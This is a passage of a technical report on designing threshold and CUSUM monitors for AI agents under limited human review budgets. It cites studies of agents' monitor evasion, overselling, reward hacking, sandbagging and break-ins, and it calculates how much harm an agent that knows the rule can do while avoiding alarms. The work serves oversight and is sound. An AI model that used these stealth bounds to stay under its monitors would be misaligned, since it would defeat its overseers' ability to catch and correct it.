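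Each new baseline has to be compared with the original reference, not with the previous baseline. If each quarterly reset can raise the baseline by 0.23 without an alarm, the baseline can rise by 0.92 in a year. After several model releases, however, the original reference describes agents that no longer exist. Running the old and new models on the same tasks at each release helps estimate how much of the difference comes from the change of model.

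Statisticians have recently built tests around fixed references for the same reason. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that a standard method ranks each new score among all the earlier ones. After a shift, the shifted scores join the comparison group and make later ones look typical. Ranking against a fixed set of scores avoids this, but any error in the set then affects every later comparison. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that ranks against a fixed set are no longer independent, and calculates exactly how each depends on the ones before.

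Liu and colleagues improve a method that uses a safety margin to allow for errors in the fixed set. In its simplest form the margin is √(ln(2/*c*)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of reference scores and *c* is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. With 1,000 scores and *c* at 5 percent, evidence starts to accumulate only when the average rank differs from the middle by more than 4.3 percentage points. For bell-curve scores, this means a shift smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations can continue indefinitely without evidence accumulating. With 10,000 reference scores, that threshold falls to about 0.05 standard deviations.

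Having two baselines also helps a reviewer interpret an alarm. An alarm from the moving baseline suggests a sudden change, while one from the old reference alone suggests slow drift. For slow drift, the reviewer should compare a sample of recent sessions with a sample from the reference period and decide whether the agents have learned something or started misbehaving. A company whose agents learn will have to do this regularly, because drift caused by learning also eventually crosses the limit. The work is manageable if the monitor opens one case per drift instead of one per score. Even then, the old reference may itself contain misbehavior, and a reviewer may mistake misbehavior for learning and approve it as the new baseline.

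## Setting thresholds to fit the number of cases people can review

Someone has to read the cases that the rule escalates, whichever baseline the designer chooses. Most of the examples so far used a false-alarm interval of 741 scores, a control-chart convention unrelated to how many reviewers a company employs. A designer with a fixed audit budget has to set the threshold based on how many cases people can read.

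### From reviews per day to a threshold

If a rule gives a false alarm once every *A* scores on average, then a day of harmless work produces about

false alarms per day = scores per day / *A*.

How the scores are divided into streams has little effect on the number of false alarms. A thousand agents with 1,000 scores each produce about as many as one agent with a million. CUSUM is an exception when streams are very short, because it starts each one at zero and needs time to build up. Correlation between streams doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it bunches them on certain days.

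Suppose a monitor produces one million scores a day and reviewers can read 50 cases. An interval of 741 gives about 1,350 false alarms a day. To bring that down to 50, the interval has to rise to 20,000, which means a threshold of 3.89 for the level rule and about 8.05 for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. The formulas behind the earlier delay tables give the price:

| Lasting shift | Level rule, interval 741 | Level rule, interval 20,000 | CUSUM, interval 741 | CUSUM, interval 20,000 |
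|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 2,860 | 35 | 85 |
| 1 | 44 | 519 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 34 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Lengthening the interval from 741 to 20,000 makes the level rule twelve times slower to detect a shift of 1, while the CUSUM needs about six more scores. Accumulation is therefore the better choice when people can review only a few cases. The level rule is faster than the CUSUM for a shift of 3 at an interval of 741, but at 20,000 it is faster only for shifts of about 4 or more. A longer interval also lets an informed agent do more harm before an alarm, as the next section explains.

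The gap is wider if harmless scores have a long upper tail. With exponential scores, the level rule's delay in detecting a shift of 1 grows from 273 scores to about 7,400, while the CUSUM's grows from 16 to about 27.

An average of 50 false alarms a day would leave no capacity to review real ones. The daily count also varies, with a standard deviation of about 7 if false alarms are independent, so it would exceed 50 on nearly half of all days and a backlog would build up. An interval of 25,000 gives an average of 40 false alarms a day and more than 50 on only about one day in 20, which seems more sensible.

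Intervals this long are not unusual in practice. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity. That is one alert for every 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, or about seven a day.

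### Why most alarms are false

To work out what share of flags are correct, a designer also needs the *base rate*, the share of sessions that contain misbehavior. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90 percent of bad sessions and 1 percent of good ones. Out of a million sessions, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. So 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9 percent, are correct.

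A monitor that caught every bad session would raise the share of flags that are real to only 1.0 percent. Reducing false positives helps far more. Half the flags would be real if the monitor flagged only about one good session in 11,000.

Measured base rates vary widely with the kind of misbehavior and the kind of work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against a written rubric for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling, in which an agent makes its work look more complete or certain than it is. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed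 code into production.

| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

These rates come from a judge model that can be wrong, and even a few mistaken verdicts per thousand sessions would noticeably change a rate of 2 percent. The near-zero rates on Transluce's own sessions are somewhat reassuring, because they show that the judge rarely labels ordinary work severe, at least on that kind of traffic.

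With the monitor from the example, 64 percent of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1.9 percent, but only 8 percent would be at a base rate of 0.1 percent. So a company can't assume that a monitor's precision on one collection will hold on another.

More serious misbehavior is much rarer. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, involving seven runs, in which its models had broken into real outside systems. That is about one run in 69 million, assuming the search found them all. No threshold on a single score could make most alarms correct when cases are that rare.

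When misbehavior is common, the real cases alone can exceed what people can review. If a company ran 100,000 sessions a day and 1.9 percent contained severe monitor evasion, it would have 1,900 real cases a day but could review only 50. Reading a sample would be enough to estimate the rate and find out what needs fixing, and escalating each case separately would make little sense.

### How many false alarms AI auditors raise

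Hall and Thompson drew the same distinction between counting misbehavior and catching it when they tested AI auditors. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that they caught about 98 percent of reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with that catch rate and a 5 percent false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3 percent of transcripts were bad. If only one in 10,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

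Hall and Thompson used transcripts from METR's (2025) MALT dataset, which contains 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in its own tests the best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. An AUC averages over all false-positive rates, but a monitor limited to 50 reviews per million scores operates only at very low ones. These AUCs may therefore not reflect how well a monitor would perform under that limit, even though they are well above those of the hospital warning scores.

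The dataset can't show how a monitor performs at a false-positive rate of one in 20,000. People checked 1,014 of its runs and found them harmless. If a monitor flagged none of these, the designer could be 95 percent confident only that its false-positive rate was below about one in 340. Confirming a rate below one in 20,000 with the same confidence would take about 60,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

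Another 8,229 runs are presumed harmless, but METR expects about 6 percent of those labels to be wrong. A perfect auditor would flag the mislabeled runs and so appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6 percent. Designers should therefore have someone read a sample of the apparent false alarms before raising a threshold to suppress them.

Hall and Thompson tried two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, as auditors, and both refused to label the logs. When a monitor refuses, the session gets no score. If that happened to one session in 1,000, a company with a million sessions a day would have 1,000 unscored sessions a day, twenty times its audit budget. Sending them to a different model is probably the best option, since treating them as harmless could let misbehavior go unnoticed and treating them as alarms would overwhelm the reviewers.

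### A fixed threshold or the day's highest scores

With a fixed threshold, the workload changes from day to day. Reviewing the 50 highest scores each day keeps it constant. If the scores are distributed as expected, the two methods pick nearly the same cases, because the 50th-highest of a million harmless scores is about 3.89.

A fixed threshold and a daily ranking differ when something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes 500 sessions a day score above 5. A fixed threshold would produce about 550 alarms, and somebody would notice. The ranking would still deliver 50 cases, leaving the other 450 bad sessions unread. Ranking has the same weakness as a moving baseline because it compares each session with others from the same day, so if every score rises, the ranking stays the same.

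The remedy is to record the 50th-highest score each day. If scores are independent, it varies by about 0.03 from day to day, so a rise of 0.1 is worth investigating. Designers who use a CUSUM can instead rank agents by their running totals and reset an agent's total to zero once a reviewer clears that agent. Without the reset, the same few harmless agents could stay at the top for days.

Ranking also means nobody sees a case until the day ends. Reviewers can avoid most of that delay by looking immediately at any case above a very high fixed threshold and using the ranking to fill their remaining review slots.

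### A second check before human review

The designer can instead keep the threshold low and have a second model check each alarm before a person sees it. In the running example, the first stage keeps its interval of 741 and produces 1,350 false alarms a day. The second model has to dismiss 96.3 percent of them to leave 50 a day.

Suppose the second check does that and passes on 80 percent of real alarms. For a shift of 1, the level rule then needs about 55 scores to get a case to a person (44 divided by 0.8), instead of 519 with the higher threshold. The CUSUM needs about 12 instead of 16. A second check therefore shortens the delay much more for a level rule than for a CUSUM, at least for lasting misbehavior.

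This arithmetic assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. In the base-rate example, the first monitor raised 90 real flags and 9,999 false ones. A second check that keeps 90 percent of the real flags and 1 percent of the false ones leaves 81 real and about 100 false. But if the second check tends to wrongly flag the same sessions as the first, it might keep 20 percent of the false flags, or about 2,000. Only about 4 percent of the remaining cases would then be real.

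Shared mistakes can also hide real cases. Anthropic ran its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the transcripts of its security incidents. The monitors missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the whole environment as simulated. Another model reading the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. A second check that uses different evidence, such as network logs or the files that changed, is more likely to be independent.

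How thorough the second check can be depends on its cost. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a rare figure for a very thorough analysis. It examines a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged. Running the models for this analysis used roughly $400,000 of API credits, and OpenAI had to raise the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

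That comes to about $300 per transcript. At that price, a company would pay $15,000 a day to analyze 50 cases and more than $400,000 a day to analyze all 1,350 alarms. The real cost should be far lower, because most alarms are much shorter than those transcripts and need only a yes or no. Still, this kind of analysis should come after the second check.

The analysis agents' judgments were also unreliable, despite the money spent. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The model they used often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it sometimes played down deception. METR still considered the investigation completely infeasible in the available time without AI help.

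### Reserving some reviews for random audits

Alarms provide no information about sessions the monitor scores low, so reviewers also have to read some sessions chosen at random, whatever their scores.

Reserving 10 of the 50 daily reviews for this purpose leaves 40 for alarms, so the false-alarm interval must rise from 20,000 to 25,000 scores. For a shift of 1, the CUSUM's delay then grows by less than half a score, while the level rule's delay grows from 519 scores to about 617.

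In return, reviewers read 300 random sessions a month. If they find no bad sessions in a month, the calculation used for auditing a new baseline puts the share of bad sessions below 1 percent, or below about 0.08 percent if they find none in a year.

Random audits are useful for measuring what the rules miss, but they are a poor way to catch rare misbehavior. If one session in 10,000 is bad, ten audits a day will find one about every 1,000 days. At the rate of severe monitor evasion that Zhang found in SWE-chat, they would find one about every five days. Even an agent that misbehaves in many sessions is unlikely to be caught this way. If reviewers pick 10 sessions out of a million, about 69,000 must be bad for them to have a 50 percent chance of picking one.

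Choosing higher-scoring sessions more often can make the estimate from the same ten reviews more precise, if misbehavior is concentrated among high scores. For example, five sessions could come from the top 1 percent of scores and five from everything else. Every session must keep some chance of selection, and the analyst must weight each finding by the inverse of that chance. With a million sessions, a bad session found in the top 1 percent counts for 2,000 sessions, and one found elsewhere counts for 198,000. If most misbehavior scores low, plain random sampling would have been better, because each finding outside the top 1 percent changes the estimate so much.

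The sample should also come from all of the company's agent traffic, including traffic that no monitor reads. Unmonitored traffic produces no alarms, so it makes any audit budget look sufficient. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside its coding tool, Claude Code, or any calls by sub-agents. The Hugging Face attack began in cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI's monitors did not run.

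### Sharing the budget between rules

A company that runs a level rule and a CUSUM together has to divide the alarms between them. The total is the sum of the two rules' alarms, or slightly less if both escalate some of the same cases. Splitting 50 false alarms equally gives each rule 25, which is a false-alarm interval of 40,000.

Splitting the budget between the two rules adds about 1.4 scores to the CUSUM's delay for a shift of 1. It also raises the level rule's threshold from 3.89 to 4.06, which increases that rule's delay for a shift of 1 from 519 scores to nearly 900 but hardly changes its delay for a shift of 5. The longer delay for small shifts doesn't matter much because the CUSUM covers them. When two rules do different jobs, splitting a budget between them slows detection only slightly, and the exact proportions aren't worth much argument.

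Splitting it between many similar rules is less attractive, because ten level rules on ten slightly different scores would each need an interval of 200,000 and would mostly catch the same sessions.

### Controlling the false share across many streams

A fixed threshold controls how many false alarms reviewers get. Sometimes it is more useful to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for this in 1995.

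It starts with a *p*-value for each stream, the chance that a harmless stream would look at least as suspicious. With *m* streams and a target rate *q*, the designer sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position *i* at which

*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ *iq*/*m*,

and escalates the first *i* streams. If the streams are independent, the false discovery rate is then at most *q*.

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and accepts a false discovery rate of 20 percent. If only one agent looks suspicious, its *p*-value must be below 0.00002, which means a standardized score above about 4.1. If 50 agents look suspicious, the 50th needs a *p*-value of 0.001 or less, or a score of at least about 3.1, and about ten of the 50 will be false alarms. The threshold drops when many agents misbehave at once, which is when a lower threshold is useful. A level rule with a threshold of 3 would give about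 13 false alarms a day however many agents are misbehaving.

The method suits a daily batch better than continuous monitoring. On a day when every agent is harmless, any alarm makes the false share 100 percent, so a rate of 20 percent permits a false alarm on up to one such day in five. If no agent ever misbehaves, a rule that runs forever with a finite false-alarm interval will still eventually give a false alarm. Every alarm so far is then false, so no such rule can keep the false share low at every possible stopping time. A daily guarantee avoids this problem but controls only each day's errors.

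It also needs accurate *p*-values far into the tail. Estimating a probability of 0.00002 directly takes well over 50,000 harmless records. Agents that share a model are also not independent, although Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee still holds under some kinds of positive correlation.

False discovery control improves only slightly on a fixed threshold if misbehavior is very rare, because there is seldom more than one suspicious stream and the strictest limit applies. It is more useful for common problems such as overselling.

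### When the monitor can't score everything

Reading every session with a capable model may cost too much, so a company may have a budget for scoring as well as for review. Scoring fewer sessions slows detection. It also reduces false alarms, which lets the designer lower the threshold, but this recovers only a little of the lost speed. If the monitor scores a random half of the million sessions, a limit of 50 false alarms allows one per 10,000 scores. The CUSUM's delay for a shift of 1 falls from 16 scores to 15, but it now takes 30 sessions to collect 15 scores.

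Choosing which sessions to score based on the monitor's earlier results works better. If 20 agents each complete one session per round and the monitor can score only one session per round, rotating through the agents gives each a score every 20 rounds. A CUSUM with a threshold of 8.05 then takes about 330 rounds to detect a shift of 1.

Alternatively, the monitor can stay with an agent while that agent's CUSUM total is above zero, then move to the next. It spends an average of about 1.9 scores on a harmless agent, so a full circuit takes under 40 rounds. When it gets to the misbehaving agent, the total has a roughly 53 percent chance of reaching the threshold before it returns to zero. If the total returns to zero first, the monitor scores the agent again on the next circuit. The average delay is about 70 rounds, including the wait for the monitor and the time the total takes to reach the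 threshold. This is less than a quarter of the delay under rotation, with the same number of false alarms per score.

This works only for misbehavior that lasts. A single harmful session still has about a 5 percent chance of being scored, whichever method the monitor uses. If the company keeps its transcripts, then as soon as an agent's total starts to rise, the monitor can also go back and score the sessions it skipped, which shortens the delay further.

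### How many test attacks reach a person

Staged filtering at AI companies now leaves very few transcripts for people to review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, combine figures from two Anthropic publications. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50. That is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

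A threshold alone could hardly reduce the flags to a number people can review. If scores follow a bell curve, a level rule that escalated one harmless score in a million would need a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. It would then take more than 11,000 scores, on average, to catch a rise of one standard deviation. The automated stages between flag and reviewer therefore do most of the selection, and their error rates matter more than the first monitor's.

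Companies don't publish those error rates. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. The supervisor in Anthropic's February report flagged 91 percent of synthetic attacks. That figure is compatible with nearly all of the flagged attacks reaching a reviewer, which would happen if later stages ranked flags perfectly, or with only about one in 2,000 reaching one, which would happen if they picked 50 out of 100,000 flags at random.

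OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases, which would also be easy for a monitor to catch. Neither company's reports let an outsider judge how well the whole process works, and GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

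GovAI wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, how long it takes, and what share of each kind of traffic they monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* finds that developers don't disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor, although Anthropic's August report gave sampling rates for separate kinds of traffic. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring both end-to-end detection, including the human reviewers, and the time it takes to review and fix a problem.

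A company could collect most of these numbers by mixing a few synthetic attacks into its live traffic without telling the reviewers. Two a day would take up at most two of the 50 places. After three months, the company would have about 180 tests, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80 percent to within about 6 percentage points. The estimate applies to real attacks only if the synthetic ones resemble them, as GovAI stresses.

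Time to detection may be the most neglected of these figures. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed another set that also had internet access. The company found that set in August 2026 while assembling records for METR, and it included an incident from January, about seven months earlier.

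## How much harm each rule lets through if the agent knows it

The longer an agent misbehaves before someone responds, the more harm it can do. Delay alone doesn't measure that harm, because slight misbehavior takes longest to detect but does the least damage per action. Multiplying the two gives a fairer measure:

undetected harm = excess per score × detection delay.

The excess is how much misbehavior raises the average score, in standard deviations. A level rule with a threshold of 3 takes an average of 161 scores to catch an excess of 0.5, which adds up to about 80 units of undetected harm. It takes an average of two scores to catch an excess of 3, which adds up to 6 units. An agent that knows the rule can choose how badly to misbehave, so the designer needs to know the largest value, over all sizes of excess, of the excess times the average number of scores needed to catch it.

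### When excess suspicion tracks harm

The product is a useful measure of harm only if more harmful actions also get higher scores. Suppose an agent leaks customer records, and leaking twice as many per session doubles its average excess. The total excess is then proportional to the number of leaked records, so limiting the total excess also limits how many records the agent can leak.

A designer can check this with synthetic attacks of different severity. If an agent leaks 50 records per unit of excess, 80 units correspond to 4,000 records. The calculation should use the kind of attack that does the most harm per unit, since an informed agent may choose it. No escalation rule limits harm that doesn't raise the scores, so the designer has to limit that harm by improving the monitor or restricting the agent.

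The measure also assumes that harm builds up gradually, as it does with leaked data or slightly sabotaged research. An agent that deletes a database has done all the damage before an offline monitor scores the act, so limiting that kind of harm depends on permissions and backups rather than thresholds.

### Attackers who control every reading

The closest comparison of rules against an informed attacker comes from research on industrial control systems. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, proposes judging a detector by the most harm an undetected attacker can do at a given rate of false alarms. A poster about the work, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots this maximum harm against the time between false alarms.

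Urbina and colleagues found that most of the earlier detectors they surveyed tested one reading at a time. In their own experiments, tests that also used past readings limited harm better for the same level of false alarms. In one experiment, at a small water-treatment plant, they made an acid pump ignore "off" commands while reporting that it was off. A test that accumulated small deviations detected the attack, which a test of single readings missed.

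*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives limits on the harm for both kinds of test. A controller predicts each set of sensor readings, and the detector measures the squared distance between prediction and readings, scaled by their normal variation. The memoryless test raises an alarm when this squared distance exceeds a threshold α. The CUSUM adds up the squared distance's excess over an allowance *b*.

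The attacker in this model is extremely powerful. It knows the plant, the controller and the detector, can replace every sensor reading, and even knows the CUSUM's current total. It can therefore cancel the random noise and never set off an alarm. Murguia and Ruths measure harm as the lasting error that the attack causes in the controller's estimate of the plant's state. Their upper limits on this error have the ratio

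limit for the memoryless test / limit for the CUSUM = √(α/*b*).

The square root appears because the detector works with squared distances. The CUSUM's alarm threshold does not appear because it allows only one large push at the start, and a stable plant recovers from that. Only the deviation that the attacker can repeat at every reading has a lasting effect, which the allowance limits.

The ratio of the memoryless test's limit to the CUSUM's depends heavily on tuning, which explains why two figures in the paper seem inconsistent. The ratio was 1.28 in a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, but Murguia and Ruths write that it is at least 2 for a system with two sensors and false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent.

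The allowance *b* must exceed the number of sensors, or the total rises even in normal operation. The reactor example sets *b* at 6, twice its minimum of 3, and α at 9.83 for a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, so the ratio is √(9.83/6) = 1.28. Lowering *b* to 3.15 would raise it to 1.77. The other comparison puts *b* close to its minimum of 2, with α between 4.60 and 9.21. The formula then gives 1.5 to 2.1, so the claim of "at least twice" holds only for false-alarm rates below about 1.8 percent. Without the square root the range would be 2.3 to 4.6, which may be the source of the claim.

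The gap widens as false alarms get rarer. With two sensors and one false alarm in 20,000 readings, α is 19.8 and the ratio is about 3.1.

The corresponding limits for suspicion scores have no square root, because the scores aren't squared distances. Over *n* scores without an alarm, a level threshold of 3 limits the total to 3*n*. A CUSUM with allowance *k* and threshold *h* limits it to *kn* + *h*. For 100 scores, the limit is 300 under the level rule and about 55 under a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.77. These limits hold even if the agent can set its own scores exactly. A change rule limits only the size of each rise, so only the top of the scoring scale limits the total.

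An attacker can do harm while setting off alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) considers attacks that set off alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. Operators who watch only the alarm rate see nothing unusual, but the readings behind those alarms can be arbitrarily extreme, so a single threshold puts no upper limit on the harm. In the simulations, the reachable harm grew noticeably only when these readings were at least ten times the threshold. Hashemi and colleagues call for combined or redesigned detectors. A company that reviews its alarms can defend itself more simply by judging each one by its own score and content, even when the number of alarms is normal.

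### Agents that can only shift their average

An AI agent normally has much less control over its scores than these attackers have over sensor readings. It can influence its scores by behaving better or worse, but it can't cancel the random variation in them. The designer can help limit this control by denying agents access to the monitor, its instructions and its past scores.

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyzes an adversary of this weaker kind, which knows the false-alarm interval γ and picks a constant excess μ. The detector is a CUSUM tuned optimally for μ, as if its designer had known μ in advance.

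Ramtin and colleagues treat the sum of the scores as Brownian motion, a continuous random path, because exact formulas then exist. If *h* is the CUSUM's threshold on the log-likelihood scale,

γ = (2/μ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1).

Solving the first formula for μ gives μ = √(2(e^*h* − *h* − 1)/γ). Multiplying the delay by μ then gives

harm = √(2γ) × (e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1) / √(e^*h* − *h* − 1).

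The false-alarm interval now appears only in the first factor. The rest depends only on *h* and peaks at about 0.543, when *h* is about 2.15, so the worst-case harm is √2 × 0.543 × √γ, or about 0.77√γ. Ramtin and colleagues prove that this harm grows as √γ, but they calculate the coefficient only for an excess of 1/√γ, where it is 0.563. Searching over every excess with the same formulas gives the larger coefficient of about 0.77.

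Intuitively, the square root arises because a constant excess over *n* scores adds up in proportion to *n*, while the random variation in the total grows only as √*n*. An excess stays hidden while its total is not much larger than the random variation, so the hidden total can be about √*n*. But *n* can't grow far beyond γ, because by then a chance alarm is likely anyway. In the worst case, detection takes about 23 percent of the false-alarm interval.

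For any given excess, the best CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same false-alarm interval. So no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee less harm than 0.77√γ. Reducing the harm further requires more frequent false alarms, a better monitor or a countermeasure that doesn't depend on the scores.

Ramtin and colleagues (2026) study separate scores instead of a continuous path and prove that the same two formulas become exact as the interval grows and the excess shrinks. The square-root law holds for both exponential and bell-curve scores, so it doesn't depend on a thin upper tail.

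The worst case depends on how harm relates to suspicion, which they assume and don't test. If harm per score is proportional to the excess raised to a power *p* between 0 and 2, their result implies that the worst case grows as γ^(1 − *p*/2). Lengthening the interval from 741 to 20,000 multiplies the worst-case harm by about 5 if *p* is 1 and about 12 if *p* is 0.5. With *p* at 0.5, an action a quarter as suspicious still does half the harm. A monitor that barely reacts to small harms is therefore especially risky when false alarms have to be rare.

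### Worst cases for practical rules

The next table gives the worst-case harm for rules that a designer could run. The figures were calculated for this report and assume independent, normally distributed scores and a constant excess. The level rule's delay is exact, the CUSUM's comes from Siegmund's approximation, and the last row is 0.77√γ. The search for the worst case leaves out very large excesses, because every rule lets the first action through, whatever its excess.

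| Rule | False-alarm interval 741 | False-alarm interval 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Level rule | 87 | about 1,800 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 | 36 | about 520 |
| Floor for any rule | 21 | about 110 |

Allowing only 50 reviews per million scores would require an interval of 20,000. At that interval, the level rule lets through about 21 times as much harm as at 741, and the CUSUM lets through about 14 times as much. The floor is about 5 times as high. All the worst cases come from excesses well below one standard deviation. Flagrant misbehavior does much less harm before an alarm. With an interval of 741, an excess of 3 standard deviations does about 6 units of harm under the level rule and 7.5 under the CUSUM.

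The level rule's worst case is even larger when scores are skewed. With exponential scores, it rises from 87 to about 270 at an interval of 741, and to about 7,400 at an interval of 20,000.

The table leaves out the change rule because a constant excess doesn't show its worst case. The change rule compares each score with the previous one, so it has only one good chance to detect a lasting rise. An excess of 2 would therefore add up to about 1,400 units on average at an interval of 741, compared with 13 under the level rule. In a slow climb, the change rule doesn't get even that one chance. A moving baseline leaves a similar gap once it absorbs the excess. In both cases, a fixed reference restores a limit on the harm.

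All these figures assume that the first alarm ends the misbehavior. If reviewers recognize it only half the time and the rule starts afresh after each dismissal, the expected harm doubles. Harm also accumulates while a case waits for review. An agent with an excess of 0.5 that produces 100 more scores in that time adds 50 units, more than the CUSUM's worst case at an interval of 741.

### Several allowances at once

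A CUSUM's total tends to fall while the average excess is below the allowance, so only chance fluctuations can raise an alarm. A smaller allowance lowers the average excess an agent can maintain this way. At a false-alarm interval of 20,000, reducing *k* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the worst-case harm from 520 to about 190, but the CUSUM then takes about 33 scores to detect a shift of 1, instead of 16.

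Running two CUSUMs, one with each allowance, avoids most of that delay. Each needs an interval of 40,000 between false alarms to keep the combined number of false alarms the same. The worst case is then at most about 320, and detecting a shift of 1 takes only 1.4 scores longer than with the single allowance of 0.5. At an interval of 741, the worst case falls only from 36 to at most 32. Using several allowances therefore helps most when a company has few reviewers and needs long intervals between false alarms.

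*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) describes an algorithm, FOCuS, that tests for every size of shift at once. The computation per score can grow without limit, so the paper also describes versions that test only a grid of sizes, each a fixed multiple of the one before. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) keeps the computation per score constant and extends the method to other distributions, which could help with skewed scores. The computation these methods need is unlikely to be an obstacle for an AI monitor, since producing each score with a language model takes far more computation than adding it to a few totals.

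An inaccurate baseline is a more serious obstacle. At a false-alarm interval of 20,000 scores, a single CUSUM would need an allowance of about 0.012 to reach the floor of 110. If the true normal mean were 0.05 above the baseline, that CUSUM would give a false alarm about every 2,100 scores instead of every 20,000. The same error would only halve the interval of a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5. Reducing the baseline's standard error from 0.05 to 0.005 would take 40,000 harmless scores instead of 400, all from agents whose normal behavior didn't change. Few companies are likely to have such a record, so the floor is better seen as a theoretical limit than as a target.

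### Undisclosed and random thresholds

The worst cases assume that the agent knows the rule, so keeping the rule secret can only reduce the harm. Murguia and Ruths point out that a CUSUM has an extra advantage here, because an attacker can't know its current total without access to the detector or every reading since the last reset. Still, an agent may learn about its monitor from documents, training data or earlier pauses, so a designer shouldn't count on secrecy to meet a limit on harm.

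Choosing the threshold at random can keep an agent unsure of its current value, even if the agent knows how the system works. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021), the defender periodically picks a threshold at random from a fixed set. The attacker knows the set and the probabilities but not the current choice, and gains nothing if the detector catches it. Each choice is independent of the earlier ones, so past thresholds don't help the attacker predict the current one. The defender may also be unsure of the attacker's goal and know only how likely each possible goal is. A linear program finds the threshold probabilities that best balance false alarms against harm.

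Suppose a monitor chooses at random between a strict threshold, which limits an undetected attack to 90 units of harm, and a lenient one, which allows 100. Attempting the full 100 fails whenever the strict threshold is in use, so it stops being worthwhile for the agent if the strict threshold is used more than 10 percent of the time. If the strict threshold limits harm to 50 instead, it has to be used more than half the time. A penalty for being caught, such as retraining, reduces how often the strict threshold is needed. If the agent counts the penalty as a loss of 400 units, the requirement in the second case falls from 50 percent to 10 percent.

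Randomizing the threshold doesn't help against the adversary that can only shift its average score, because noise already makes the time of the alarm uncertain. Suppose a company sets the interval between false alarms to 13,333 for a random half of its streams and 40,000 for the other half. False alarms are as frequent as they would be with an interval of 20,000 for every stream. But even with the best CUSUM for the agent's chosen excess, the average worst-case harm rises from 109 to about 119, because harm increases more in the lenient half than it decreases in the strict half. Random thresholds are worth using only if agents might be able to control their scores precisely.

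Precise control may also leave a pattern. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, add two tests to a threshold detector and try them on a ground vehicle. One checks whether prediction errors are symmetric around zero. The other counts runs, unbroken stretches of rising or falling values. A window of 30 random values has 19.7 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, while a steady climb has one.

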